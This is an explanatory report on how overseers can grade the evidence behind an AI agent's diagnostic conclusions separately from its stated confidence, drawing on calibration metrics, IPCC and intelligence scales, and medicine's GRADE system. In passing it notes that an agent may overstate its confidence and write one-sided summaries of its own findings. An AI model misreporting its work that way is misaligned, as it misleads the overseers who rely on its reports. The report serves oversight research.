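# Rating the evidence behind an AI agent's conclusions separately from its stated confidence

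## Stated confidence, strength of evidence and being right

An AI agent is a model that works through several steps with tools, such as searches, tests or log queries, before it answers. Some agents investigate an outage, an illness or an accident and end with a diagnostic claim, a conclusion about what caused or explains that case. The agent often gives a number for how sure it is, which this report calls stated confidence and research papers call verbalized confidence. The overseer is the person or institution that must then decide whether to act on the claim, usually before anyone knows whether it is right. One proposal for helping the overseer is to have someone other than the agent rate the agent's evidence. The proposal draws on GRADE, the most widely used system for rating evidence in medicine, which sorts bodies of research into high, moderate, low and very low certainty.

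Suppose an online shop's checkout fails on two nights, and a different agent investigates each failure. On the first night, the agent suspects a configuration change. It undoes the change on a test copy of the system and the errors stop, then it restores the change and the errors return. It states with 90% confidence that the change caused the failure. On the second night, the other agent finds one log warning about a slow database from a few minutes before the failure and looks no further. It states, also with 90% confidence, that the database caused the failure.

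An overseer may want to know whether each claim is true, but that could take weeks to find out and may never be known. The overseer may also want to know how probable the agent says the claim is, which is the same in both reports. A third question is how well the evidence supports the claim. Anyone with the record of what each agent did can judge this immediately, and the two cases differ greatly. This is called certainty of evidence, meaning how far the evidence gathered justifies relying on a conclusion, as judged by someone other than its author.

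None of these determines the others. The slow database may have brought the checkout down, in which case the second agent was right on weak evidence. The first agent's test could mislead if the test copy differs from the live system in a way that matters.

### Scoring the number against the outcome

One way to study stated confidence is to collect many claims, find out which were right, and compare the results with the confidence stated for each. Stated confidence can do well or badly in two separate respects.

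Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of claims that prove right. Under the usual definition, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a fraction *p* of all predictions made with confidence *p* are correct, so nine in ten of the claims an agent puts at 90% should hold up. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right claims above wrong ones, regardless of the score's actual values. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, makes the same distinction but calls the two properties "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction".

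A small example shows how much these can differ. Two agents each make ten diagnoses and get seven right, so the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are right, is 70% for both. One agent states 70% confidence every time. The other states 95% confidence in each of its seven correct diagnoses and 85% in each of its three wrong ones.

| | Says 70% every time | Says 95% when right, 85% when wrong |
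|---|---|---|
| Share of diagnoses right | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, taken over bands of confidence. Sort the claims into bands, find the gap between average confidence and share right in each band, and average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the claims:

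ECE = Σ (claims in band ÷ all claims) × |share right in band − average confidence in band|

The agent that always says 70% has answers in only one band, where its confidence matches its accuracy. With bands ten points wide, the other agent has answers in two. Its seven right answers have a stated confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 100%, and its three wrong ones have a stated confidence of 85% and an accuracy of zero, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. If a single band runs from 80% to 100%, the ECE for the same answers drops to 0.22, the difference between the agent's average confidence of 92% and its accuracy of 70%. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bands can even change which of two methods scores better.

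AUROC is the chance that a random right claim scores above a random wrong one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect sorting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Seven right and three wrong diagnoses make 21 such pairs. The agent with two numbers wins all 21, so its AUROC is 1. The agent with one number ties on every pair, and a tie counts as half a win, so its AUROC is 0.5. Medical papers often report the C-index, or concordance index, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome. The C-index also covers outcomes spread over time, such as survival, where it measures how often the patient with the higher risk score has the event first.

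The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent can push ECE towards zero just by reporting its overall accuracy every time, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Even so, in the example, the agent that sorts perfectly gets a slightly worse Brier score than the one that cannot sort at all.

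A decomposition that Lin and colleagues take from the statistician Allan Murphy explains why the two agents' scores are so close. The score equals a reliability term minus a resolution term, plus a term fixed by the base rate. The reliability term is zero under perfect calibration, and the resolution term grows as the confidence levels separate easy cases from hard ones. The base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both agents. The agent that always says 70% has zero for the other two terms, so it scores 0.21. The other agent's poor calibration adds 0.2185 and its separation of easy cases from hard ones subtracts 0.21. These nearly cancel, so it scores 0.2185.

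Which agent an overseer should prefer depends on what else the overseer knows. Someone who hasn't seen the second agent's record will take 85% to be fairly safe, and be wrong each time. Someone who has seen the ten results can accept everything at 95%, recheck everything at 85%, and make no mistakes, provided the pattern carries over to new cases. No cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones for the agent that says 70% every time. Poor calibration therefore looks like the easier fault to fix, though fixing it requires a set of cases with known answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, however, rates AUROC as less useful for deployment, because a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps the same AUROC. That argument has some force for diagnosis in particular, since an overseer facing a single outage has only one claim and nothing to rank it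 against.

Real models show the same split between calibration and resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence (ECE 0.036), consensus in the model's behavior (0.043) and a signal read from inside the model (0.037). The differences in ECE were not statistically significant. Yet the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, which the ECEs alone would not reveal. Each signal was measured on a different set of questions, so the comparison is not exact.

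Training can lower a model's calibration error without making its stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with the reward *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and *c* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier penalty. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its answers among a few favored high confidence values, which was enough to bring its average confidence into line with its accuracy.

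Accuracy is separate from both stated confidence and strength of evidence. Lin and colleagues note that a success rate measures the agent's performance but not whether the confidence estimate predicted its failures. Both agents in the table have the same success rate.

Every figure in that table except the average stated confidence depends on which diagnoses were right, and an evaluator could fill in the whole table without looking at the evidence in the logs. For the two checkout failures, the evaluator can read the logs but doesn't have the correct diagnoses.

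### Probability and weight

Long before AI, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that a probability leaves out how much evidence it is based on. He made the argument in a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that Cambridge University Press put online as *The Weight of Arguments* (2012). For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A new piece of evidence can raise or lower the probability, but "it will always increase its 'weight'".

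Keynes's example is a pair of urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with no reason to expect more of either color. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the argument for that probability has more weight for the first. Weight is also separate from probability in the second checkout failure. Suppose the agent runs another query and learns that the database had recovered before the checkout went down. Its 90% confidence should fall, perhaps by a lot, even though its view of the outage now rests on more evidence.

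This difference in evidence may not matter for action. If both agents' 90% figures are calibrated, a bet on either claim at the same odds pays equally well in the long run, because the second agent's figure already accounts for its thin evidence. Keynes, too, opened the chapter unsure how much importance to attach to the idea.

Weight does seem to matter for at least one decision, which is whether to look further before acting. One more query could easily overturn the database diagnosis, while the configuration diagnosis has already survived the obvious test. But Keynes could find no principle for when to stop collecting evidence, and called the problem very confusing. The objection also assumes that the stated 90% is right. A single suggestive log line rarely justifies 90% confidence, so an overseer who sees the two together has some reason to doubt the figure.

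There is no agreed way to measure weight. Peden (2018) acknowledges this in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, but defends using the imprecision of a probability as the measure. Weight is also narrower than certainty of evidence, because it concerns only the amount of relevant evidence. An overseer will care at least as much about how good the sources are and whether they agree.

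### Two scales in climate science and intelligence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors use two scales, confidence and likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Likelihood expresses a probability in words. "Exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%, "likely" means 66–100% and "virtually certain" means 99–100%.

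The IPCC's use of "confidence" can mislead readers from AI research, where an agent's confidence is a probability. The IPCC uses the word for a judgment about the evidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret it probabilistically.

The rules for combining the scales put the evidence first. Where agreement is low and evidence limited, authors describe both in those words and give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. Where agreement is high and the evidence robust, they may give either. A likelihood given without a confidence level implies that confidence is high or very high. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. The same rule would be worth having for agents, because their 50% can mean either. Authors must also leave a traceable account of how they judged the evidence. A lone log line would count as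 limited evidence under this scheme, and it is hard to see how an author could use it to justify stating 90% without a confidence level.

US intelligence analysts also state likelihood separately from confidence, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Likelihood has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80%, which differs from the IPCC's definition. Confidence describes how sure the analyst is of the basis for the judgment, and it may depend on the logic of the case, the quantity and quality of the source material, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Readers have to weigh the two together, because neither ODNI nor the IPCC provides a formula for combining them.

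A critique from the US National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released as NIU (2024), suggests that this has worked fairly badly. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, which the directive had left undefined. Senior readers complained that they could not follow statements mixing the two scales, which led to the ban on mixing them in one sentence. Confusion continued after the ban, and most products appeared to default to "moderate".

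NIU attributes part of the problem to the idea itself, calling the two judgments "separate but not separable" because the same factors affect both. It makes sense to say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia" with moderate confidence, but not to say "almost certainly" with low confidence. According to the critique, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried, and then dropped, a system in 1976 that used percentages for the judgment and letters for the analyst's confidence in the source material. A graded agent report would look similar.

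IPCC authors have had similar but milder problems. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes earlier criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. These precedents show that serious institutions have found one number insufficient, but they are much weaker evidence that readers decide better with two. In both systems, the people who reach a conclusion also rate the evidence for it, whereas someone other than the agent judges the certainty of evidence for an agent's conclusion.

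An overseer could deal with the two 90% reports in several ways. They could grade the evidence from outside, rating the tested configuration change well above the lone log line regardless of the agent's stated confidence. They could also calibrate that confidence, by training the agent or correcting its figures afterwards, until a single log line no longer yields 90%. If that worked well enough, a separate grade might add little. Or they could ignore the stated confidence, run the agent on past outages whose causes are known, and trust it as far as its accuracy there warrants. Calibrating the agent and measuring its accuracy both require cases with known answers. Grading can start without such cases, but they are needed to check whether the grades predict which conclusions are right.

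## How evidence-based medicine rates certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people dissatisfied with existing grading systems, and more than 120 organizations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* Raters usually apply it to a systematic review, which gathers the studies on one question and often pools their results into a weighted average. Under the Working Group's definition, raters judge how sure one can be that the real effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or inside a chosen range. They therefore need a definite claim before they start, such as "this drug prevents at least ten deaths per thousand patients".

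### Choosing what to rate

A GRADE question names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Most treatments have several outcomes that matter, and each gets its own certainty rating. Guideline developers using *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), can score the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9. Outcomes scored 7 or above count as critical to the decision.

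The rater then picks a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two: the null, meaning no effect, and the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the pooled estimate is larger than the minimal important difference, the rater judges how certain it is that the benefit is important. If the estimate is smaller, the rater judges how certain it is that the treatment makes little or no difference.

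The choice of threshold can change the certainty rating even when the data stay the same. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 6 to 52. A rater who asks only whether the drugs save lives has no reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval shows a benefit. If the minimal important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes unimportant effects, and the rater lowers the rating by one level. If it is 5, the whole interval lies above the threshold and the rating stays the same. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is right. Guyatt and colleagues want it to reflect what patients value, but they let review authors use the null (no effect) if they prefer to leave that judgment to a guideline panel.

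Randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low certainty because of confounding, meaning that people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome.

The rule has an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Researchers followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Almost nobody has a perforated bowel in a given month without a procedure, so a comparison group would add little, and the study's evidence on these harms is as good as a rigorous trial's.

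### Reasons to rate down

Raters then look for problems in five domains. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, though the rating can't fall below "very low".

Risk of bias is the danger that a study's methods push its result in one direction. Raters begin with the individual studies. For randomized trials, many use RoB 2, a tool from Cochrane, the international network that publishes systematic reviews. It covers randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. ROBINS-I is a similar tool for non-randomized studies, with seven domains that include confounding. A rater who uses ROBINS-I may start observational studies at high, but should then nearly always take off two levels for confounding and selection, which brings them to low, where they would otherwise have started.

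*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both tools as hard to apply and favors ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool that uses six core items to assess trials. Whichever tool they use, reviewers decide for themselves when to call a study high-risk. One review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding did so after a single failed item, while another, on an antipsychotic and bone fractures, required three. Guyatt and colleagues write that they do not know how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias and "are unlikely ever to know."

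They give a procedure for moving from single studies to the whole body of evidence. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result (more than 65%, or 55% on a stricter cut-off), the rater usually lowers the rating by one level. If low-risk studies carry at least 35% to 45%, the rater compares the two groups of studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.00 day in low-risk trials and 4.41 days in high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. In a review of colostrum for preterm babies, the reductions in time to full feeding were similar in the two groups of trials (4.19 and 3.47 days), so the reviewers used all the trials and again did not lower the rating.

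The likely direction of a bias also matters. Trials of the malaria drug primaquine were not blinded, so clinicians knew who was taking the extra drug and would, if anything, have blamed it for too many symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers reasonably did not lower the certainty rating.

Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies of the same question. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two invented sets of four trials. The pooled risk ratios (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) are almost identical, at 0.73 and 0.74. In one set, the risk ratios of all four trials are between 0.71 and 0.76. In the other, treatment cuts the risk by more than half in two trials and raises it by 17% and 25% in the other two, and the confidence intervals of the first pair do not overlap those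 of the second. Only the second set gives reviewers a reason to lower their rating of certainty for inconsistency.

Many reviewers also report I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. It is 0% for the consistent set and 93% for the other. But I² can be high simply because the studies are precise. Thirteen trials of local painkiller injections after knee replacement have an I² of 95%, yet twelve of them favor the injections. A rater can ignore the I² when asking whether the injections reduce pain at all, but should mark the evidence down when asking whether they reduce it by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, because five of the trials fall short of that.

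If studies disagree because of a difference between patients or treatments, and the reviewers predicted this, they rate each group separately. A single study cannot lose a level for inconsistency. Agreement between studies does not raise the grade, so reviewers give no separate credit for triangulation, which means testing one conclusion by several methods whose likely errors are unrelated.

Indirectness is a difference between what the evidence is about and what the conclusion is about. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give the example of antibody drugs for covid-19. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the drugs reduced deaths. Then the omicron variant took over, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralized it poorly. The quality of the trials had not changed, but they were now very indirect evidence about current patients.

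Certainty can fall just as much when a trial measures a different outcome from the one of interest. In advanced kidney disease, for example, abnormal calcium and phosphate levels can lead to fractures and heart attacks. If a trial measures only calcium and phosphate, its evidence about fractures could drop two levels of certainty, whereas evidence from a trial that measures bone density might drop one.

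Most differences between the people studied and the target group don't lower the certainty rating, since relative effects seldom differ between, say, men and women. To lower it, the rater needs a positive reason to expect a different effect. When nobody has studied the target group, that reason has to come from an understanding of the mechanism, which Guyatt and colleagues admit is less secure than data.

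Evidence is imprecise when there is too little data to rule out results that would change the decision. In a review of reduced-dose corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimated effect of the lower dose was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If a difference of 10 deaths per 1,000 is important, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so reviewers lower the certainty rating by two levels.

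Raters apply an extra check to very large effects, because dramatic early results often fail to replicate. When a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than about 30% to 40%, they compare the total sample with the number of patients a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. If the sample is too small, they can lower the evidence's rating by a level even though its confidence interval does not cross the threshold.

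Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. The US Food and Drug Administration had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. They never published 22 of the other 36 trials, and they published 11 as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51.

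Raters rarely have such records, so they look at a funnel plot, which charts study size against result. A lopsided plot suggests that small studies with disappointing results are missing, but it can have other causes, and the method works poorly with fewer than ten studies. A set of small trials mostly paid for by industry is also grounds for suspicion. Raters choose only between "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and they probably can't say much more about studies they haven't seen.

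### Reasons to rate up

Reviewers may also raise the rating of observational evidence by one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because confounding is unlikely to produce an effect that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for infants who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating one level.

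A dose-response gradient, where more of the cause brings more of the effect, is another reason to rate certainty higher, but it can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the higher their risk of pancreatic cancer, but the actual cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The Cochrane handbook's chapter on GRADE, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), gives the remaining reason evidence can go up, which is that any plausible bias still present would work against the finding. For example, if doctors gave a treatment mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others, confounding probably hid part of the benefit.

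### What the four levels mean

The table lists the official meaning of each level, as NHMRC states it, and the wording Guyatt and colleagues recommend for describing a benefit.

| Level | How the true effect relates to the estimate | Wording for readers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very confident that it is close | The treatment has a benefit |
| Moderate | Probably close, possibly very different | The treatment likely has a benefit |
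| Low | May be very different | The treatment may have a benefit |
| Very low | Probably very different | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

None of these definitions includes a probability, so nobody can check the levels for calibration as they could check an agent's stated confidence of 90%. The definitions have also changed. *Evidence-based core information for health communication of tobacco control* still uses an older version, in which high certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. That is close to Keynes's idea of weight. The version in the table concerns how close the true effect is to the estimate, and the Working Group's current definition concerns which side of a threshold the true effect is on. These last two can give different ratings for the same evidence. If a drug prevents somewhere between 50 and 200 deaths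 per 1,000, a rater can be very sure that it prevents at least 10 but quite unsure how many.

### What Core GRADE changed

Much of the procedure above follows Core GRADE, a series of seven articles that The BMJ published in 2025, beginning with *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025). Guidance on GRADE had accumulated over 20 years in many papers, some of them out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents the series as a concise replacement for people who write reviews and guidelines. The series covers only comparisons of one treatment with one alternative.

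Within that scope, the series gives raters fewer options. They use the null or the minimal important difference as a boundary, with no further boundaries between small, moderate and large effects. They class each study as having a high or low risk of bias. They need not consider lowering a rating by two levels for inconsistency, which the Core GRADE group found was hardly ever justified. Only a large effect or a dose-response gradient can raise a rating. When bias works against the finding, raters consider it as part of risk of bias, as with primaquine.

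The GRADE Working Group still requires raters to consider all eight domains explicitly, including opposing bias as a reason to rate up, and discourages modified versions of its system. It has also launched the GRADE Book, which Cochrane (2025) describes as the group's official source, with major changes based on decision thresholds. Raters therefore have two current sets of guidance that mostly overlap.

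### A worked example

Antibiotics often give children diarrhea, and a Cochrane review examined whether probiotics prevent it. Schünemann and colleagues reprint the review's summary-of-findings table, the standard format for reporting GRADE ratings. In four trials with 624 children over five, 11.2% of those not given probiotics had diarrhea. The risk ratio was 0.81 (interval 0.53 to 1.21), which gives a rate of about 9% with probiotics, or 2.2 fewer cases per 100 children (interval 5.3 fewer to 2.4 more).

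| Step | Judgment | Level after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomized trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Trials lost track of many children | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | No deduction | Moderate |
| Indirectness | No deduction | Moderate |
| Imprecision | Few cases, and an interval that includes appreciable benefit and harm | Low |
| Publication bias | No deduction | Low |

The review therefore concludes that probiotics "may" decrease diarrhea in these children. For children under five, it included seven trials with 1,474 participants, and diarrhea fell from 22.3% to 8.9%. These trials had the same problem with follow-up, but the confidence interval was far from no effect. The certainty of that evidence therefore stayed at moderate, and the review concludes that probiotics "probably" help.

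Under the Core GRADE rules, both the conclusion about the older children and its certainty rating depend on the threshold. If the smallest difference that matters to families is 2 cases per 100, the estimate of 2.2 is an important benefit. But the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, which usually lowers the rating by two levels. Risk of bias has already lowered it by one, so the certainty is very low. If the smallest difference that matters is 3 cases per 100, the estimate counts as little or no effect, and the interval crosses only the threshold for benefit. The result is then low-certainty evidence that probiotics make little difference. The review's own conclusion fits a null threshold with a single deduction for imprecision.

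Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, also advises raters not to rely on arithmetic alone. One user asks about two large trials with a risk ratio for death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The reply favors taking off two levels for imprecision if there are no other problems. If the rater has already taken off a level for another domain, however, they should look at the whole picture and may take off only one for imprecision, to avoid ending at very low. Another reply says ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making them.

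This sensibly guards against silly results, but it also lets a rater choose the grade first and allocate the deductions afterwards. The domains then organize and expose the rater's judgment more than they produce it. Evidence is needed to show whether different raters reach the same grade and whether the grades predict anything.

### One outcome, written reasons and a separate recommendation

Schünemann and colleagues reprint another table, on compression stockings for long flights, in which the ratings for the same treatment range from high to low depending on the outcome. The table rates as high the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins, cutting them from 10 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk travelers. It rates the evidence on clots in surface veins as moderate, because the confidence interval includes a small increase in clots, and the evidence on swelling as low.

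Stockings reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale (interval 4.5 to 4.9), a large and very precise effect. But nobody had validated the scale, and the people scoring the swelling knew who had worn stockings. More data of the same sort would narrow the interval without fixing either problem.

The high rating for deep-vein clots might be lowered under the newer rules. The risk ratio is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.26. For effects this large, Guyatt and colleagues tell raters to consider taking off two levels if the top of the interval is at least three times the bottom, and here it is 6.5 times. A rater could reply that the absolute risk with stockings is estimated precisely, at between 0 and 3 per 1,000.

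Readers can have that argument because the table gives the numbers and the reasons. Cochrane requires review authors to justify and document every rating, ideally after two people have rated the evidence independently and then agreed. A reader who thinks the loss to follow-up in the probiotics trials was harmless can restore the level deducted for it and see what changes, which would not be possible if the table said only "low".

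GRADE also keeps certainty apart from the strength of a recommendation. Guideline panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear, as *Core GRADE 7* explains. When a panel needs one certainty rating across several outcomes, it usually takes the lowest among the critical ones, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

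A decision can be difficult even when the evidence for each effect is highly certain, for example when a drug definitely prevents some strokes and causes some serious bleeding. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. After omicron made the antibody trials very indirect evidence, the World Health Organization's panel issued strong recommendations against the drugs because they were very unlikely to work.

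### Diagnostic tests

GRADE's treatment of diagnostic tests concerns a different question, though it seems a natural model because an agent's conclusion is a diagnosis. Studies of test accuracy compare a test's results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. They report sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative.

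Reviewers usually assess the risk of bias in such studies with QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). The 2011 version, QUADAS-2, covers how researchers selected patients, how they carried out and interpreted the test, how good the reference standard was, and whether every patient received it at about the right time. A study that compares obviously ill patients with healthy volunteers makes a test look better than it is, because the hard cases are missing. So does one in which the person reading the scan already knows the diagnosis. Reviewers also judge how well the study's patients, test and reference standard match the review question, which is close to GRADE's indirectness.

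GRADE then applies its usual domains to the whole body of accuracy studies, with some adjustments. Measuring accuracy does not require randomization, so a sound study that tests patients whose diagnosis is in doubt can start at high certainty. To judge imprecision, raters using *GRADE guidance 37* first decide what would count as a very accurate, accurate, inaccurate or very inaccurate test, given the consequences of testing. They then compare the confidence interval with those thresholds. Accuracy is only indirect evidence that testing helps patients, since a correct diagnosis may not lead to a treatment that works.

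Even high certainty about a test's accuracy does not settle whether a particular patient has the disease. Suppose excellent studies show that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 10 of 1,000 people are sick, the test correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time. If 500 of the 1,000 are sick, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. The certainty rating for the test's accuracy could be high in both settings. Neither percentage includes what a doctor may know about the patient, such as an earlier scan or a mislabeled blood sample.

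Measuring an agent's accuracy on past outages is like measuring the accuracy of a medical test, while judging whether one log line supports one diagnosis is more like examining one patient's chart. NHMRC lists versions of GRADE for prognosis, environmental exposures, animal studies, economic evidence and qualitative research, among others, but none for the cause of a single event.

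## The case for grading an agent's evidence from outside

Many of the flaws that GRADE raters look for also occur in an agent's investigation. An agent may search only for evidence that supports its first guess, or rely on a graph from the wrong week. An overseer can spot such flaws during an outage, before anyone knows whether the diagnosis is right.

Like GRADE's tables, an outside grade also gives people specific reasons they can dispute, and most reasons for a low grade suggest a check that could raise it. If an agent states only that it is 90% confident, an engineer who doubts the conclusion has no stated reason to challenge. But if a grader writes "memory figures from one server out of twelve", the engineer can reply that the servers are identical, or get the memory graphs for the other eleven.

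The grade also doesn't have to depend on how sure the agent sounds. Training can raise an agent's stated confidence without changing what it finds, and a grader who works from the findings should give the same grade as before. But the grader has to read the agent's tool calls and their results, because a model that overstates its confidence may also write a one-sided summary. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets a similar rule for software work. When an agent reports that it has finished, the work is ready for checking, but it counts as complete only on independently observed evidence.

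Asking the agent to grade its own evidence would be cheaper, but it may not work. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports tests of 22 open models on 45,134 clinical claims that already had evidence grades. The researchers could recover a claim's grade from a model's internal activity, but not from the grade the model stated. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, so today's best models may do better.

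Some visible flaws are associated with wrong diagnoses. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had six open models diagnose faults in two cloud systems, then used GPT-5 to search 3,073 of the records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. The clearest warning signs were fixing on one hypothesis too early, choosing evidence arbitrarily, keeping a claim despite contrary evidence, and repeating steps without progress. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when a record contained one of these.

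Relying on evidence too weak for the claim, the failure closest to a low grade, was associated with more correct diagnoses. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. Each agent had to offer three hypotheses, and it could be flagged for a weak third guess even when its first was right. So the study can't settle whether weak evidence predicts error. Its models also diagnosed faults poorly. The best one had the right fault among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one.

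### Evidence grading in computing and AI research

Software researchers have applied GRADE to their own literature for years. *State of the Art of Agile Governance* (2014), a systematic review modeled on a 2008 review by Dybå and Dingsøyr, uses GRADE to rate the evidence in its field as low. All but eight of the studies were observational, and many described their methods poorly. The reviewers did not test GRADE itself.

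Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, went further. They reviewed 2,289 studies of how AI systems choose which component, model or agent should handle a task, and adapted all five GRADE domains to rate their findings. No standard tool existed for risk of bias in machine-learning papers, so they built one and tested it on 48 papers. Two independent evaluations agreed on 77% of the overall judgments, a kappa of 0.66. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

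The authors confirmed the certainty ratings without any such test. The starting level of a rating can matter as much as any of the domains, but it is inconsistent here. In the text, comparisons between families of techniques start at low certainty, but in the table of ratings every finding starts at high. One such comparison has concerns about both bias and indirectness and still ends at low, which makes sense only if it started higher.

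Jarmak sorts the evidence for claims about coding agents into four groups: strong, directional, corroborating, and null or conflicting. Several accounts of the same incident count as one. In an audit of twelve items, Jarmak lowered six grades because the source supported a hazard or a related result rather than the recommended remedy. Jarmak has released a sample of 20 practices for outsiders to grade blind, but has not yet reported how much the raters agree.

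Those schemes grade published work, but others grade an AI system's own conclusions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that evidence "licenses" a scientific claim if it provides the support that a claim of that strength requires. A claim's truth doesn't guarantee that it is licensed, or the reverse. Under this proposal, a system without enough evidence can collect more, weaken the claim, narrow its scope, or present it as possible rather than shown. The paper's one simulation is only an illustration.

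*Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) built a similar idea into software. For each claim, the system uses separate fields to record the support, its source and the model's confidence, so that high confidence can't make up for missing support. This worked in controlled experiments. In a more realistic experiment, the system linked claims to exactly the right objects and records only 17% of the time. The paper does not claim any benefit in deployment.

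*Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a research system for psychiatry, rates the quality of the studies behind a hypothesis and separately rates how well they apply to the patient. *AgentStripes* (2026) separately rates how well an agent performs a function and how that performance was checked. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets the top performance score but a low evidence level. The evidence levels rank kinds of checks and are explicitly not probabilities.

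### Translating GRADE to an investigation

None of these schemes grades a claim about what caused one particular event. The translation of GRADE below is this report's own proposal. Parts of it have precedents, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

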